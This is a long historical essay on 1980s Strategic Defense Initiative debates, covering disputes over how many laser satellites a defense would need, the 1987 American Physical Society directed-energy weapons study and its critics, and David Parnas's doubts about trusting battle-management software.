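Jastrow cared even more about what would happen if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Carter had assumed that the number of satellites must grow in proportion to the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require four times as many satellites. Gregory Canavan and his colleagues at Los Alamos concluded in August 1984 that the number of satellites grows roughly as the square root of the number of missiles, so twice as many satellites would be enough.

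Both rules are correct under the right conditions. For example, suppose the missiles are spread evenly over a huge area and each satellite destroys the 75 nearest to it, taking an average of 2 seconds each, so it finishes in 150 seconds. If the number of missiles quadruples and the defender doubles the number of satellites, each satellite has 150 missiles to destroy but covers half the area. The average squared distance to a target therefore falls by half. Firing time is proportional to the square of the distance, so each missile now takes an average of 1 second, and the satellite again finishes in 150 seconds.

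If all the missiles are in one place, the extra satellites are spread across every distance from it, so the average firing time stays at 2 seconds. With twice as many satellites, each needs 300 seconds to fire at its 150 missiles, which is too long, so the defender has to quadruple the fleet instead. Carter's paper gave the same result for a different reason. It placed the satellites in clusters, and adding satellites to a cluster doesn't bring any of them closer to the targets. Jastrow called this an error. Carter replied that he had used clusters to keep the explanation simple and that they had little effect on most of his calculations.

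In a letter to Commentary, Carter wrote that the square-root rule would hold only if the missiles were spread uniformly over an enormous area and the lasers flew at the same altitude as the missiles. Soviet missiles stood in a band running from east to west. A satellite at 1,000 kilometers also cannot get closer than 800 kilometers to a booster at 200 kilometers, however many other satellites there are. He thought the relationship was closer to proportional, and cited recent work at Livermore.

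The results in the Livermore report favored Jastrow. They showed that 60 satellites at an altitude of 300 kilometers could destroy 97 percent of the missiles from 1,400 silos, and that 90 satellites could do the same against 2,800 silos. The square-root rule predicts that the larger force would require 85 satellites, while scaling in proportion to the number of silos predicts 120. However, the comparison covered only one doubling of the number of silos, and the satellites were in a very low orbit, where the square-root rule works best.

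Garwin answered with an argument about retargeting, which he made in a detailed paper in December 1984 and in Nature in 1985. By Jastrow's account, the December paper accepted the square-root rule for lasers that switch targets instantly, but assumed that each switch takes an average of 3 seconds. Extra satellites can shorten the firing time because they put lasers closer to their targets, but they don't make mirrors turn faster. The next table extends the earlier example, with an average firing time of 2 seconds before the Soviet buildup.

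| Conditions | Satellites needed after missiles quadruple, for every 100 before |
|---|---|
| Missiles spread out, instant retargeting | 200 |
| Missiles spread out, 0.1 seconds to retarget | 205 |
| Missiles spread out, 3 seconds to retarget | About 290 |
| All missiles in one place | 400 |

Jastrow agreed that a delay of 3 seconds would invalidate the square-root rule and ruin the defense. But he pointed out that SDI's design goal was 0.1 seconds, and he expected engineers to reach it by using special coatings to steer the beam electronically while the mirror stayed still. Researchers were still studying this technique, so the rule depended on a technology that nobody had yet shown to work in a weapon.

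Bethe, Garwin and four other members of the group also wrote to *Commentary*. They claimed that Canavan's paper repeated one of their own original mistakes, four months after they had publicly corrected it. Canavan and Hammond (1988) took up the problem again for less powerful lasers in *Constellation Sizing For Modest Directed Energy Platforms*.

### What remained in dispute

The growth rule mattered because it affected the marginal cost of the defense, which soon became one of the Nitze criteria. Jastrow and his critics both used a price of $1 billion per satellite. Suppose 100 satellites can handle 1,400 missiles and the Soviet Union adds another 4,200. Under the square-root rule, the United States pays $100 billion for 100 more satellites, or about $24 million for each new missile. If satellites must instead grow in proportion to missiles, it pays $300 billion for 300 more, or about $71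 million for each new missile.

The two sides disagreed far more about the price of a missile. Bethe and his colleagues put the cost of 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles at $50 billion, or about $17 million each. Jastrow, working from the cost of the American MX, put it at $400 billion to $1 trillion, or at least $133 million each. If the new missiles burned as long as the old ones, the Soviet Union would win this race at the lower price and lose it at the higher one, whichever rule applied.

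Assumptions about the missiles themselves made just as much difference. Bethe and his colleagues took Livermore's figure of 120 lasers for 1,400 boosters launched from one place, with 150 seconds to destroy them. They then calculated how many lasers would be needed for 3,000 boosters that left only 40 seconds:

120 × (3,000 / 1,400) × (150 / 40) ≈ 964

Jastrow did not dispute the multiplication, but he argued that the Soviet Union would never put all its new missiles in one place. Missiles launched together from there would reach their American targets at different times, which would cost the Soviets the advantage of surprise. Staggering the launches would let the lasers destroy the missiles one by one. Assuming that the missiles were spread out reduced the number of satellites needed by a factor of about three. He also assumed boosters like the MX instead of fast-burning ones, which left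 him with 88 satellites.

Jastrow had a good case on location, but a weaker one on burn time. In letters in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file, both sides cited the Fletcher team. Bethe and his colleagues wrote that a study for the team had found that a fast-burning booster would lose at most 20 percent of its payload. Jastrow put the loss at a quarter to a third, and said the team did not expect the Soviet Union to have such boosters before the twenty-first century. But on the team's own research timetable, a fleet of lasers might not have been ready much before the boosters that could defeat it.

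### What the correction changed

The panel had concluded that a total defense was unattainable if the Soviet Union exploited the weaknesses of the proposed systems. Its main reasons were countermeasures, the fragility of satellites, and weapons such as cruise missiles that the defense was not designed to stop. None of these reasons depended on the figure of 2,400, which the panel had calculated by assuming that the enemy did nothing in response.

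A smaller fleet is cheaper, but it also gives the attacker fewer satellites to destroy. Jastrow expected a dozen or so of his 100 satellites to be over the Soviet missile fields at any time, so an attacker who disabled that dozen could open a gap. He answered that satellites could carry armor and guns, and that an attack on them would give the United States warning. But Bethe and his colleagues quoted Edward Teller, one of SDI's best-known supporters, as saying that orbiting lasers "could be destroyed in advance of an attack". The Office of Technology Assessment studied both classified and unclassified evidence for its full 1985 report and found that ways to protect the satellites had yet to be worked out.

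The correction therefore didn't change the panel's main conclusion, but it weakened the case against SDI. The panel had listed the need for thousands of stations first among its findings, as a sign that lasers would be absurdly expensive even against a passive enemy. With 300 stations, that argument was much weaker. Bethe and his colleagues later wrote that their errors had "hardly any bearing" on their overall assessment, which was true of the conclusion but less true of how they had presented it.

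### How the panel handled its mistakes

The satellite count was one of two errors in the study. The panel had also calculated that a particle-beam weapon would weigh 40,000 tons, because it assumed that a wide beam needs a wide accelerator, but a beam can spread after it leaves a small accelerator. Jastrow put the correct weight at 25 tons. The panel replied that his figure included the accelerator but not the much heavier magnets needed to widen and aim the beam.

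Garwin acknowledged both mistakes at a Senate hearing on 24 April 1984, five weeks after the study came out. Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, had already explained them to the senators that day, and also said that the group had "done a service to the country in raising these issues". Garwin wrote in his testimony that the change to the accelerator would save "a great deal of weight", but the stenographer missed the line, and the printed record later had "height" instead of "weight".

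Jastrow thought the panel's members had checked their results less carefully because the results agreed with what they already believed, but he did not accuse them of deceit. He was willing to bet that they would have checked an answer of ten satellites very thoroughly. His explanation is plausible, since both errors made the defense look harder. The panel pointed to all the assumptions it had made in the defender's favor, but those assumptions did not prevent mistakes in its calculations.

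The panel had at least published enough for others to find its mistakes. It also issued a correction quickly, in five weeks, although the revised figure of 800 was still far too high. But few readers of the original study would have seen the testimony. Months later the magazine Science 84 was still reporting that a defense would need 2,400 laser stations. Reason's *A Down-to-Earth Guide to Star Wars* contrasted estimates of 2,400 and 90 satellites, and of 40,000 and 25 tons, and said that the key to the debate was not in technical reports. A printed correction giving the old number, the new one and the reason for the change would have made that claim harder to make.

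## The American Physical Society study of directed-energy weapons

The American Physical Society (APS), the professional society of US physicists, released its study on 23 April 1987. Fifteen specialists with security clearances had worked on it for a year and a half, with SDIO's cooperation. Supporters of SDI could not object that it was one person's work, as they could with Carter's paper, or that it came from a group that had opposed the programme from the start, as they could with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The specialists concluded that nobody yet knew whether engineers could make lasers and particle beams good enough to stop missiles, and that finding out would take a decade or more of research.

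### The panel and its limits

The APS Council, the society's elected governing body, authorized the study in November 1983. It wanted an unclassified report by people who had seen the classified evidence. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, welcomed the idea a month later. He thought such a study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

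The cochairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Eight of the fifteen members, including Bloembergen, taught at universities. Five worked at government-funded laboratories such as Sandia and the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, one taught at West Point, and Patel worked in industry. Some members had ties to the programme through their own SDI research, but those ties gave them a reason to be optimistic about beam weapons, which makes their doubts more credible.

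The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave the study $200,000, and the APS paid the rest. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had offered to seek federal money, but the study used none. A separate committee of six senior physicists, led by George Pake of Xerox, reviewed the work for the Council. Its members included Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory, Charles Townes, who had defended Carter's paper, and Herbert York, a critic of SDI.

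The panel studied lasers, particle beams and the equipment they would need, such as mirrors, sensors and power supplies. It did not review kinetic interceptors, discuss battle-management software in detail, or address any questions of cost, arms control or strategic stability, according to Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. The society had promised at least rough cost estimates in its grant proposal, but Pake's committee later explained that not enough was known about the hardware to make them.

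Much of this restriction came from the government. Physics Today's *SDI attempts to zap APS directed-energy weapons report* says that DeLauer, Keyworth and SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson, asked the panel to keep to directed-energy weapons. DeLauer also warned against "clouding the study with policy evaluations". The panel once considered adding kinetic weapons, but this would have required more members and time.

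The panel gained a lot from accepting these limits. SDIO gave it secret briefings and access to restricted laboratories, and members with very different political views signed a unanimous report. When the report came out, SDIO's deputy for technology, Louis Marquet, called it "very responsible" and said that the panel and the programme had given each other A's.

SDI's focus shifted while the panel was working, and by early 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first deployment that used only kinetic interceptors. Yonas (1987), SDIO's former chief scientist, said in *SDI Progress* that the programme had made its most extensive advances in rocket-launched interceptors. The panel's report on beam weapons could not settle whether to deploy those interceptors. The report still mattered for the longer term, because SDIO's April 1987 annual report called directed-energy weapons the key to defeating whatever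 missiles the Soviet Union built in response to the first defenses.

### The gap for each weapon

The table compares the best results the panel reported with its estimates of what missile defense would require. It uses the corrected figure for chemical lasers.

| Weapon | Best result | Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride and deuterium fluoride chemical lasers | More than 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts | About 20 times |
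| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts, as the stated gap implies | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules in one pulse | 100 megajoules in one pulse or short burst | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, at a wavelength near 1 micrometer | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Neutral particle beam | Either enough energy or enough current, but not both | 0.1 amperes at a few hundred million electron volts | 100 times in voltage, and 100 times in the share of time the beam is on |
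| X-ray laser | A demonstration powered by a nuclear explosion | No figure given | Unknown |

Chemical lasers were the closest to what was needed, but the panel considered them less attractive than some other lasers because of their long wavelengths. A laser at 1 micrometer is about eight times as bright as one at 2.8 micrometers with the same power and mirror, according to the brightness formula in Carter's paper. The iodine laser, also chemically powered, has a shorter wavelength of 1.3 micrometers, but its best output was very low.

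Excimer lasers produce short ultraviolet pulses from an electrically excited gas such as krypton fluoride. The panel wanted ten pulses a second of 100 megajoules each, an average power of 1 gigawatt. Free-electron lasers send a beam of electrons through a magnetic field that makes them wiggle and give off light. These lasers had reached 1 gigawatt in brief peaks, but at a wavelength of 8 millimeters, thousands of times too long. Some of the physics needed for high power at short wavelengths had been worked out only in theory.

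A neutral particle beam starts as a beam of hydrogen ions. The machine accelerates the ions, then strips off their extra electrons, leaving neutral atoms that the earth's magnetic field cannot bend off course. The weapon could not reach below an altitude of about 120 kilometers because air would turn the atoms back into charged particles. The panel also considered electron beams, which a laser would guide by creating a channel of charged gas ahead of them. Experimenters had made this work over 95 meters, but a weapon might need more than 1,000 kilometers.

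A few members with the necessary clearance examined the X-ray laser, whose supporters were making larger claims in secret. They confirmed that it had worked in a test but found no proof that it could become a useful weapon.

Ground-based lasers raised further difficulties. Clouds block the beam, and the panel calculated that five sites with independent weather would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one was clear, and seven sites 99.97 percent. These figures fit sites that are each cloudy about 30 percent of the time, since 0.3⁵ is about 0.0024. The light would also have to travel up through the air to a relay mirror and then to a "fighting mirror" closer to the missiles. In the article *Star Wars Technology*, Yariv, a member of the panel, put the necessary power at about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power reactor.

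The panel thought the Soviet Union could launch half a million warheads and decoys, so a boost-phase defense that destroyed 80 percent of the boosters would still leave 100,000 objects for the later layers to deal with. The panel agreed with Carter that satellites are easier to destroy than boosters, and noted that an attacker would have much more time to target them because their orbits are known. Yariv compared putting such equipment in orbit to leaving an expensive car on the street in a dangerous neighborhood every night for a decade.

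### Why the gaps had to close together

The panel wrote that the various improvements had to be "achieved in a mutually consistent manner", which is why a 20-fold gap in power may be much harder to close than it looks.

Suppose engineers build a laser with 20 times the power, but the extra heat distorts the beam and makes its spot on the target 4.5 times as wide. The spot's area is then about 20 times as large, so each square centimeter of the missile receives no more light than before. Heat also causes problems in other parts of the system. If a 1-gigawatt beam strikes a mirror of 100 square centimeters, each square centimeter receives 10 million watts. Even a coating that absorbs only one ten-thousandth of that light has to get rid of 1,000 watts per square centimeter.

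A larger main mirror would concentrate the beam better, but the panel thought that a single telescope wider than about 8 meters would be too heavy to swing quickly from one missile to the next. Designers could combine smaller telescopes instead, but these would need 10,000 to 100,000 small actuators to keep the light waves in step, whereas manufacturers sold systems with several hundred. For a laser on the ground, more power also heats the air in the beam's path, which spreads the beam further.

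Richard Zare, a chemist on the panel, compared the task to scaling up a car by a factor of a thousand. It is unclear whether that means its weight, volume or speed, and the designer might have to start again.

### A decade before a decision

The panel did not say that directed-energy weapons would fail. Patel told reporters that "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". The panel estimated that, even in the best of circumstances, it would take a decade or more to learn enough for an informed decision about the weapons' effectiveness and survivability. Building them would take longer, and the panel foresaw no substantial deployment before 2000. It also warned that moving to engineering tests too early would freeze the technology at an inadequate level and take money from better ideas.

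The ten-year timetable was the least well-supported of the main conclusions. SDIO's dossier on the dispute, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), complained that the body of the APS report contained no analysis to justify a specific timetable. Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, agreed. He told a newspaper that ten years was a "tremendous overgeneralization", because the technologies were at different stages and the panel had not examined each one in any detail. He said it might take longer or a lot less.

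However, the panel did give a general reason, which was that designers of past projects this size had typically frozen the technology several years before deployment, and the basic science more than a decade before that. Other critics objected that the estimate was not new. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes (1987) wrote that SDI scientists had long said some of these weapons would need at least ten years. Ten years from 1987 is 1997, and SDIO wanted to be ready for a development decision in the 1990s, so the two sides were closer on timing than the argument suggested.

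### Seven months of classification review

The APS panel could not publish without formal clearance, as Carter and OTA had, because its members had received classified information on condition that the government could check the text. A classification review covers only secrecy, but it gave the programme under study some influence over what was published.

Patel and Bloembergen gave SDIO more than 800 typed pages on 25 September 1986. They believed the text was already unclassified, and SDIO promised a quick review, according to *At long last, Graham becomes Reagan's science adviser*, a news story in Physics Today. In December SDIO told them it considered about half of the report classified. Just before Christmas the two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph. Members of the study group then rewrote the sections in question, often substituting their own calculations or references to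 published work.

Marquet announced at the end of January that the report was about to appear. Instead it went to the State Department, the Energy Department, the three armed services and other offices. On 21 March Patel received a version with so many cuts that the panel and the review committee found it unacceptable. He negotiated, the Pentagon restored some of the material, and SDIO gave its final approval on 10 April. Two government offices had opposed publishing the report at all, but Abrahamson had insisted throughout that it should be published.

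Pake's committee compared the public version with the original and described the cuts as "small but significant". In his letter to the Council, which Physics Today excerpted, Pake wrote that the only serious loss was that the panel could not discuss some Soviet countermeasures in detail. He also assured readers that no existing secret information would invalidate the basic conclusions. This assurance was valuable because only people with access to the secrets could give it, but outsiders could not check it. Because the missing passages described ways to defeat the weapons, the public version probably made the defense look slightly better than the original did.

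### How a gap of 20 became 100

The review also helped cause the report's most embarrassing mistake. According to Physics Today, an early draft gave the correct power for the best chemical laser. SDIO changed the number during the classification review, so the text said only that such lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts. After Aviation Week printed the true figure, SDIO relented and let the panel write that the power had exceeded 1 megawatt.

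The panel corrected its chapter on lasers but forgot the first of the 26 conclusions in the summary. There the old number remained, along with the comparison based on it. The requirement was 20 megawatts, so the two versions of the gap were:

20 megawatts / 200 kilowatts = 100

20 megawatts / 1 megawatt = 20

Both statements about the laser were literally true, since a laser that exceeds 1 megawatt also exceeds 200 kilowatts. But the summary wrongly stated that power had to increase by "at least two orders of magnitude", and the APS repeated the factor of 100 in its press release. By then, secrecy could not easily excuse the mistake, because Marquet had spoken publicly of "megawatt-class experiments" with chemical lasers at a physics meeting on 30 January, almost three months before the release. The society's newsletter later printed a summary of his talk next to the article by Yonas.

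An unnamed panel member called the conflicting numbers "an editorial boo-boo". SDIO said that it had commented only on classification and that the APS was responsible for the content. That is fair with regard to the final proofreading, but the numbers would not have conflicted if SDIO had left the original one alone.

The panel corrected the conclusion when *Reviews of Modern Physics*, one of the society's journals, published the full report in July 1987. As with the Union of Concerned Scientists' figure of 2,400 satellites, the old number remained in use after the correction. Yariv still used the factor of 100 in his article the following winter.

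The corrected number alone makes the weapon seem closer than it was. Bloembergen and Patel pointed out that the laser with the record output could not be scaled up to much higher power. Engineers would have to start from another design, which nobody had demonstrated. Still, the error was in the first specific claim in the summary, and it weakened the panel's general statement that every candidate needed improvements of a hundredfold or more.

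### SDIO's "snapshot in time"

SDIO had a statement ready before the report's official release. It praised the technical chapters as an "objective independent appraisal" but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also said the report was a "snapshot-in-time" that recent progress had overtaken, with some technologies improving by several orders of magnitude. This last criticism was strange, since the government had held the report for most of the intervening period.

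Panel members answered the specific examples at their press conference:

- SDIO said it had shortened the wavelength of one free-electron laser by a factor of 800, from 8 millimeters to 10.6 micrometers. Panel members considered the comparison spurious, because a shorter wavelength says nothing about power. The new wavelength was also still about ten times longer than the panel's target.
- SDIO said that the electron source for another free-electron laser was 100 times brighter. Andrew Sessler, an accelerator physicist, replied that this was only one component, a long way from an accelerated beam and further still from a laser. He called it "an important step, but still a small step".
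- SDIO reported a source for particle beams that ran continuously and produced more current than required. This did answer one sentence in the report, which said that no such source had operated continuously. But Bruce Miller of Sandia said that accelerators still needed the hundredfold increases in voltage and operating time.

SDIO's test accelerator was designed for 5 million electron volts, and the panel wanted a few hundred million. SDIO called the remaining increase in particle energy "a modest extrapolation". The advances that were supposed to refute the panel's conclusion were real, but none of them changed it.

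### Canavan's recalculations

The most substantial criticism came from Gregory Canavan, the Los Alamos physicist who had argued for the square-root rule in the dispute over satellites. His paper of about 70 pages appeared in May 1987. In November, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) covered ten disputed points. The table shows the main numerical differences, including some from a statement that Canavan and Lowell Wood of Livermore prepared for House Republicans in May.

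| Quantity | APS panel | Canavan and Wood | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase needed in chemical-laser power | 100 times, corrected to 20 | Less than 10 times | Panel's error, then different assumptions about Soviet missiles |
| Average power of an excimer laser | 1,000 megawatts | 6 megawatts | Size of the spot on the missile, and number of lasers |
| Power of a free-electron laser | 1,000 megawatts | 4 megawatts | One laser on the ground or many smaller ones |
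| Electricity for a particle beam in battle | 1,000 megawatts, later 200 | 30 megawatts | Panel's unclear wording, then different ranges and beam energies |
| Routine electricity for a satellite | 100 to 700 kilowatts, later about 100 | A few kilowatts, or little over 10 for the largest | Unsettled satellite designs |
| Warheads left on a shielded ten-warhead missile | 5, later 6 or 7 | 1 or 2, later 3 to 5 | Thickness and placement of the shield |

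Canavan and Wood described the excimer figure as an error by a factor of 160. They used a formula from the report itself, in which each square centimeter of the target must absorb 5 kilojoules. With a spot 10 centimeters in radius, and a laser four times as powerful to make up for losses on the way, the energy per missile is

5 kilojoules × π × 10² × 4 ≈ 6 megajoules

Canavan then assumed ten lasers, each destroying one missile a second, so each needs 6 megawatts and all ten need about 60. The panel had assumed a single laser that destroys ten missiles a second. Comparing the total power in each case therefore reduces the factor of 160 to about 16.

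The rest of the difference comes from the size of the spot. In June Patel said that the calculation Canavan used dealt with X-rays and admitted that the panel should have labelled it more clearly. In November he and Bloembergen argued that 10 centimeters was the smallest spot for a valid laboratory test, not the smallest a weapon could achieve. They expected a weapon's beam to be 30 centimeters to 1 meter across after travelling a long way through the air and reflecting off several mirrors. This would require at least 25 megajoules on the target, or 100 at the laser. Canavan offered no way to get a smaller spot over that distance, so the panel's argument was stronger on this point.

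The free-electron laser figures differ for similar reasons. Canavan took Carter's kind of 20-megawatt chemical laser and reduced its power in proportion to the shorter wavelength, which gives about 4 megawatts for a laser in orbit. The panel was describing one laser on the ground that would supply the whole defense. It had to do the work of about 50 of Canavan's lasers and make up for a further loss of at least a factor of five:

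4 megawatts × 50 × 5 = 1,000 megawatts

Canavan thought there was no reason for one laser to do everything, and SDIO agreed with him on that point at a congressional hearing. The panel answered that SDIO's own planners had rejected systems of many small ground-based lasers. Both figures were arithmetically correct, but they were estimates for different systems, and SDI still had no agreed design.

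The summary said that weapons such as particle accelerators would need about 1 gigawatt of electricity. In its reply, the panel gave a figure of 200 megawatts, with a possible range of 100 to 1,000, and it reworded the conclusion for the journal. This was more a correction than a clarification, because the original figure was five times the panel's own best estimate. Canavan's figure of 30 megawatts assumed a less energetic beam, which he thought would be useful in early defenses.

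Satellites also need "housekeeping" power for tasks such as cooling, communications and steering. A National Review column based on Canavan's work claimed that the panel had overestimated this power by a factor of 30. But SDIO had told the panel to expect about 50 kilowatts. That was half the panel's later figure, but several times what Wood and Canavan said the largest satellites would use. The panel maintained that even a few tens of kilowatts would require a nuclear reactor, since large solar arrays would be easy to attack.

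Wood and Canavan argued that even with a fast-burning booster, a particle beam could hit the bus while all its warheads were still aboard. The bus would rise above the lowest altitude the beam could reach about 12 seconds before it could safely start releasing decoys. Whether 12 seconds is enough depends on what counts as destroying the bus. By the panel's figures, a beam of the required current would need about 10 seconds to wreck the structure, so it could destroy one bus in that time. Canavan thought a tenth of a second would ruin the electronics, so the beam could disable about 120 buses if it could switch targets instantly.

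Bloembergen and Patel wrote that the disagreement was only about the values to put into the equations, not about the physics or the equations themselves. Canavan granted that the report "may have good physics" but wanted its projections redone or removed. He also endorsed a claim, made in a letter in the Wall Street Journal, that one calculation was wrong by a factor of up to 2²⁰, about a million. The letter writer had mistaken the $1.2 billion cost of the entire Hubble telescope system for the cost of its mirror, which was $5 million. The panel had made no cost estimates, and it had explained the sentence in question to him before he published the letter.

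### The attack on the panel's good faith

Frederick Seitz, a former president of the APS, called the report "not worthy of serious consideration". At a briefing for House Republicans on 19 May, he said that its errors always made missile defense look harder, and he likened the lower standards he saw in the society's journals to the decline of German physics under the Nazis. Seitz chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee and headed the George C. Marshall Institute, whose published plan called for kinetic defenses in the 1990s.

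Wood and Canavan argued that the panel made these errors because it had not checked results that matched its expectations, the same explanation Jastrow had given for the mistakes of 1984. This may be right about the factor of 100. But the critics were looking for errors that hurt SDI, so it is not very surprising that they listed only such errors. Half of the items on their list were also disputes about assumptions.

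Wood and Canavan's complaints about procedure were stronger. The panel had not asked SDIO for a technical review during the classification review, and a technical reader would probably have noticed the conflicting laser figures. The report also had no anonymous peer review. Pake's committee had read it, but they said that none of its six members had worked in these technologies for at least 25 years, that two were public opponents of SDI and that two more had expressed doubts privately. When Physics Today asked Canavan about Wood's remarks on politics, he distanced himself from them, although the written statement carried both their names. He said "There was no cabal" and blamed the panel's math.

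Seitz had also asked for a critical paper to appear alongside the report in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, but came away thinking this was unlikely. Edward Teller later said that the society had refused to publish the critics. Bloembergen replied in *The Scientist* (*Letters*) that the critics had always been free to submit manuscripts. Canavan received equal treatment in *Physics Today*, but not until seven months after the report's release.

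The Heritage Foundation became more hostile to the study within a month. On 24 April Holmes called it "basically good physics--as far as it goes" and objected mainly that it ignored kinetic weapons. He was right that the report could not rule those out, but wrong that it contained no serious analysis of the Soviet threat or of countermeasures. It had a chapter on Soviet missiles and their possible improvements and another on survivability, and the government had removed some of the detail he found lacking. By 21 May, Holmes (1987) was repeating the charges by Seitz, Wood and Canavan in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* and calling on the APS to withdraw the report.

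### The Council's statement

On 24 April, the day after the report came out, the APS Council adopted its own statement. It began with four of the panel's findings and then gave opinions that went much further. The Council said that an effective defense was likely to be decades away, "if ever", and that building prototypes or deploying parts of SDI too soon risked enormous waste. It also said that SDI should not control security planning or arms control, and that there should be "no early commitment" to deploying any of its components.

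The Council had not commissioned a study of most of these questions. Its advice against early deployment was especially open to criticism because the components then under consideration were kinetic interceptors, which the panel had deliberately not assessed. The press release nevertheless described lasers and particle beams as the main weapons of SDI.

Fourteen of the seventeen people on the study's list, which included its executive officer and a consultant, objected in an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987). They complained that the Council had put their findings and its own opinions on the same page, though they did not say its views were wrong. They did not want to be associated with statements on "matters neither we nor they studied".

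Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who had led an APS study of nuclear reactor accidents, wrote that he had handled this differently. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change emergency planning. Each time, he answered that his group had deliberately not taken a position and that he would gladly give his personal opinion the next day. He then avoided publicly stating his views on nuclear power for six months so that people would read the report first.

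Seitz called the Council's statement "twice removed from the technical facts" and used it as evidence that the society was acting politically, an argument Holmes took up in his second paper. But SDIO had called the study's conclusions too pessimistic before the Council acted, and Holmes's first attack does not mention the statement. SDIO dismissed the Council's views as unrelated to the study, while planning to use the report as a benchmark for its own progress. Wilson's contacts in Washington also paid attention to the report and ignored the statement. The statement therefore probably did little damage to the study, though that damage was avoidable.

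Val Fitch, the society's president, said he had seen only one reference to the Council's statement in the press. The Council had been planning a statement for more than two years and had waited for the panel to finish. The Council meets infrequently, and one of its meetings happened to fall soon after the Pentagon cleared the report. Fitch conceded that it might have been better not to repeat the panel's conclusions, and that the timing may have made the report easier to discredit.

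## Whether the battle-management software could be trusted

The APS panel did little to assess battle-management software, although every sensor and weapon in the defense would depend on it. The software would have to run the whole battle mostly without human help. In 1985 SDIO asked nine specialists how to build the computing for battle management. One of them, the computer scientist David Parnas, resigned on 28 June and told SDIO that nobody would ever be able to trust the software.

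### Parnas's argument

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and a consultant to the US Navy who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. SDIO was paying the panel's members $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, a New York Times story (Mohr, 1985). Parnas said he did not object to weapons development in general. He sent SDIO eight short essays with his resignation letter, and two scientific journals soon published them. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the reasons software is less reliable than other engineering products.

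A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so an engineer who has measured a few loads can predict the rest. In software, however, changing a single digit can send a program down a completely different path. Computer circuits have the same problem in principle, but they consist of many copies of a few small parts, and engineers can test each kind of part in every possible state. Software has little of this repetition and far more possible states.

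Programmers therefore find many of their errors only when people use the program. Parnas recalled that the Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. He thought military software became reliable only through such corrections. SDI's software would have no comparable period of use, and he listed other properties that made things worse:

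- The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the battle.
- Nobody could predict which computers, sensors and communication links would still be working.
- The calculations would have strict deadlines, but nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance.
- The war would be over before anyone could correct an error.
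- The software would have to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons, each with complex software of its own that other people kept changing.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that no one could know before a war that the software would work, so his argument did not require him to show that it would fail, which he could not do.

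He also reviewed research that might help. Mathematicians could prove that a program meets its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI. The lack of one also ruled out "automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a specification. He was harsher about the artificial intelligence of the time, which often meant copying human experts' rules of thumb and adding a new rule whenever the program failed. "One never knows when the program will fail", he wrote. He also doubted that there were any human experts to copy for telling warheads from decoys in space.

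Better programming methods would help somewhat. Since 1977 Parnas had been rebuilding a Navy program with the best methods academics could offer. The Navy had expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on. He found that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. He also found that they worked best for people who had already built something similar, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI.

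Other computer scientists had similar doubts. Herbert Lin of MIT said that "no program works the first time", and his December 1985 *Scientific American* article, "The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense", warned that reliable software for such a defense might be impossible. Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He said that SDI was a research program to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

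### The panel's reply

The remaining members, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and reported in December. They included Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California and Charles Seitz of Caltech (not Frederick Seitz, the critic of the APS study). SDIO had chosen them and was paying them, so their technical review was not fully independent. They still severely criticized the work of SDIO's contractors.

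The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that engineers could develop the necessary hardware and software technology within several years, provided they chose the right overall design. The contractors had not done so. They had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5 percent of the cost. The group judged most proposed designs infeasible because they required overly sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately.

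The contractors had closely followed a model by the Fletcher team in which every part of the defense had all the information it might need about every object in the sky. The Eastport group wanted the defense organized more like an army. Satellites would form small battle groups that exchanged detailed information about nearby missiles perhaps every hundredth of a second. Each group would send a summary to the next level up, which might update its picture only every second or so. The higher levels could update more slowly because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, and what happens thousands of kilometers away does not immediately matter to a satellite.

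Loosely coordinated satellites waste some shots because two may fire at the same missile. The group estimated from preliminary simulations that satellites choosing their own targets during the boost phase would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense, or 1,200 instead of 1,000. The group thought simpler software was worth the extra shots.

The greater benefit was that engineers could test a single battle group and infer how the whole defense would perform. The group pointed out that the United States already trusted its nuclear missiles on this basis, although it had never launched them all at once. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large force to succeed, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

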